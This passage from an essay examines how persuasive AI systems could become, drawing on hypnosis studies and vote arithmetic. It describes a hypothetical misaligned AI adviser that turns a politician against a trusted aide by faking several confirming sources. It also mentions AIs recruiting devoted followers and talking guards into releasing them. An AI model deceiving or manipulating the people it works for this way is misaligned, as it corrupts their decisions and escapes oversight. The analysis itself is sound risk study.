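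In the same interview, Mercier accepted the suggestion that persuasive ability might peak not far above that of the most charismatic humans, mainly because people are so inattentive. AI's lead of 4 or 5 points over coached debaters fits this forecast. It is harder to explain why vigilant listeners could barely tell when a persuader was making false claims.

Hypnotists generally need a suggestible person who is willing to take part, so hypnosis doesn't show that the right words can bypass vigilance altogether. In a 1965 study, Martin Orne and Frederick Evans asked hypnotised volunteers to pick up a venomous snake and throw acid at an assistant, after making sure that nobody would get hurt. Nearly all of them tried, but so did volunteers who were only pretending to be hypnotised, evidently because they trusted the experimenters.

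An AI might discover better methods by studying more conversations than any hypnotist could. But skill with willing people may be a poor guide to what works on unwilling ones. For example, a salesman who is good at selling cars to people who came in to buy one will sell very few to people who don't drive.

### Slightly superhuman may be enough

Many worries about AI don't require it to reach the top of the scale. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay focused on governments, describes a hypothetical busy politician whose AI adviser tries to turn him against a trusted human adviser by saying that the human is secretly undermining him. A think tank's report, emails from voters and a remark by his chief of staff all seem to confirm this, but each traces back to the same AI.

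According to the essay, such an AI could probably get most people to believe slightly crazy things like this, but not that 1 + 1 = 3, and it is unlikely to need to do more. The politician wants the same things as before but is wrong about who is helping him get them. The scenario assumes that the AI is trying hard to deceive him and that nobody has taken precautions. A rival AI might expose the lie, but the politician would then have to decide which AI to believe.

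A small effect on each person can also have a large effect on a group. Suppose each of 101 legislators has a 45% chance of supporting a bill and decides independently of the others. The bill then has about a 16% chance of winning a majority. If an AI raises each legislator's chance to 55%, the bill's chance rises to about 84%. The effect would usually be smaller in practice, because real legislators follow their parties and often decide early. But it could still change the result of a close vote without changing anyone's deepest wants.

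An AI that can choose its listeners has an even easier task. If it can reach 100 million people and one in 10,000 would devote themselves to its cause, it can gather 10,000 followers. It could do a great deal with them, even though it might never persuade Marta or Bryan Caplan. Persuading a particular guard is harder. Role-played tests in which someone talks a guard into releasing an AI are weak evidence either way, since everyone involved knows that no real AI will escape.

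People can also defend themselves in ways that software can't. Someone who spots a new trick can warn others, and a campaign that sees its opponents using AI can use it too. These defences work better against a slow effort to change public opinion than against a single lie to a minister who has to decide by morning. They also depend on who has the best systems. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the expert study's warning that AI persuasion could concentrate influence among the already powerful, and its suggestion that cheap persuasion could help small charities and people who represent themselves in court.
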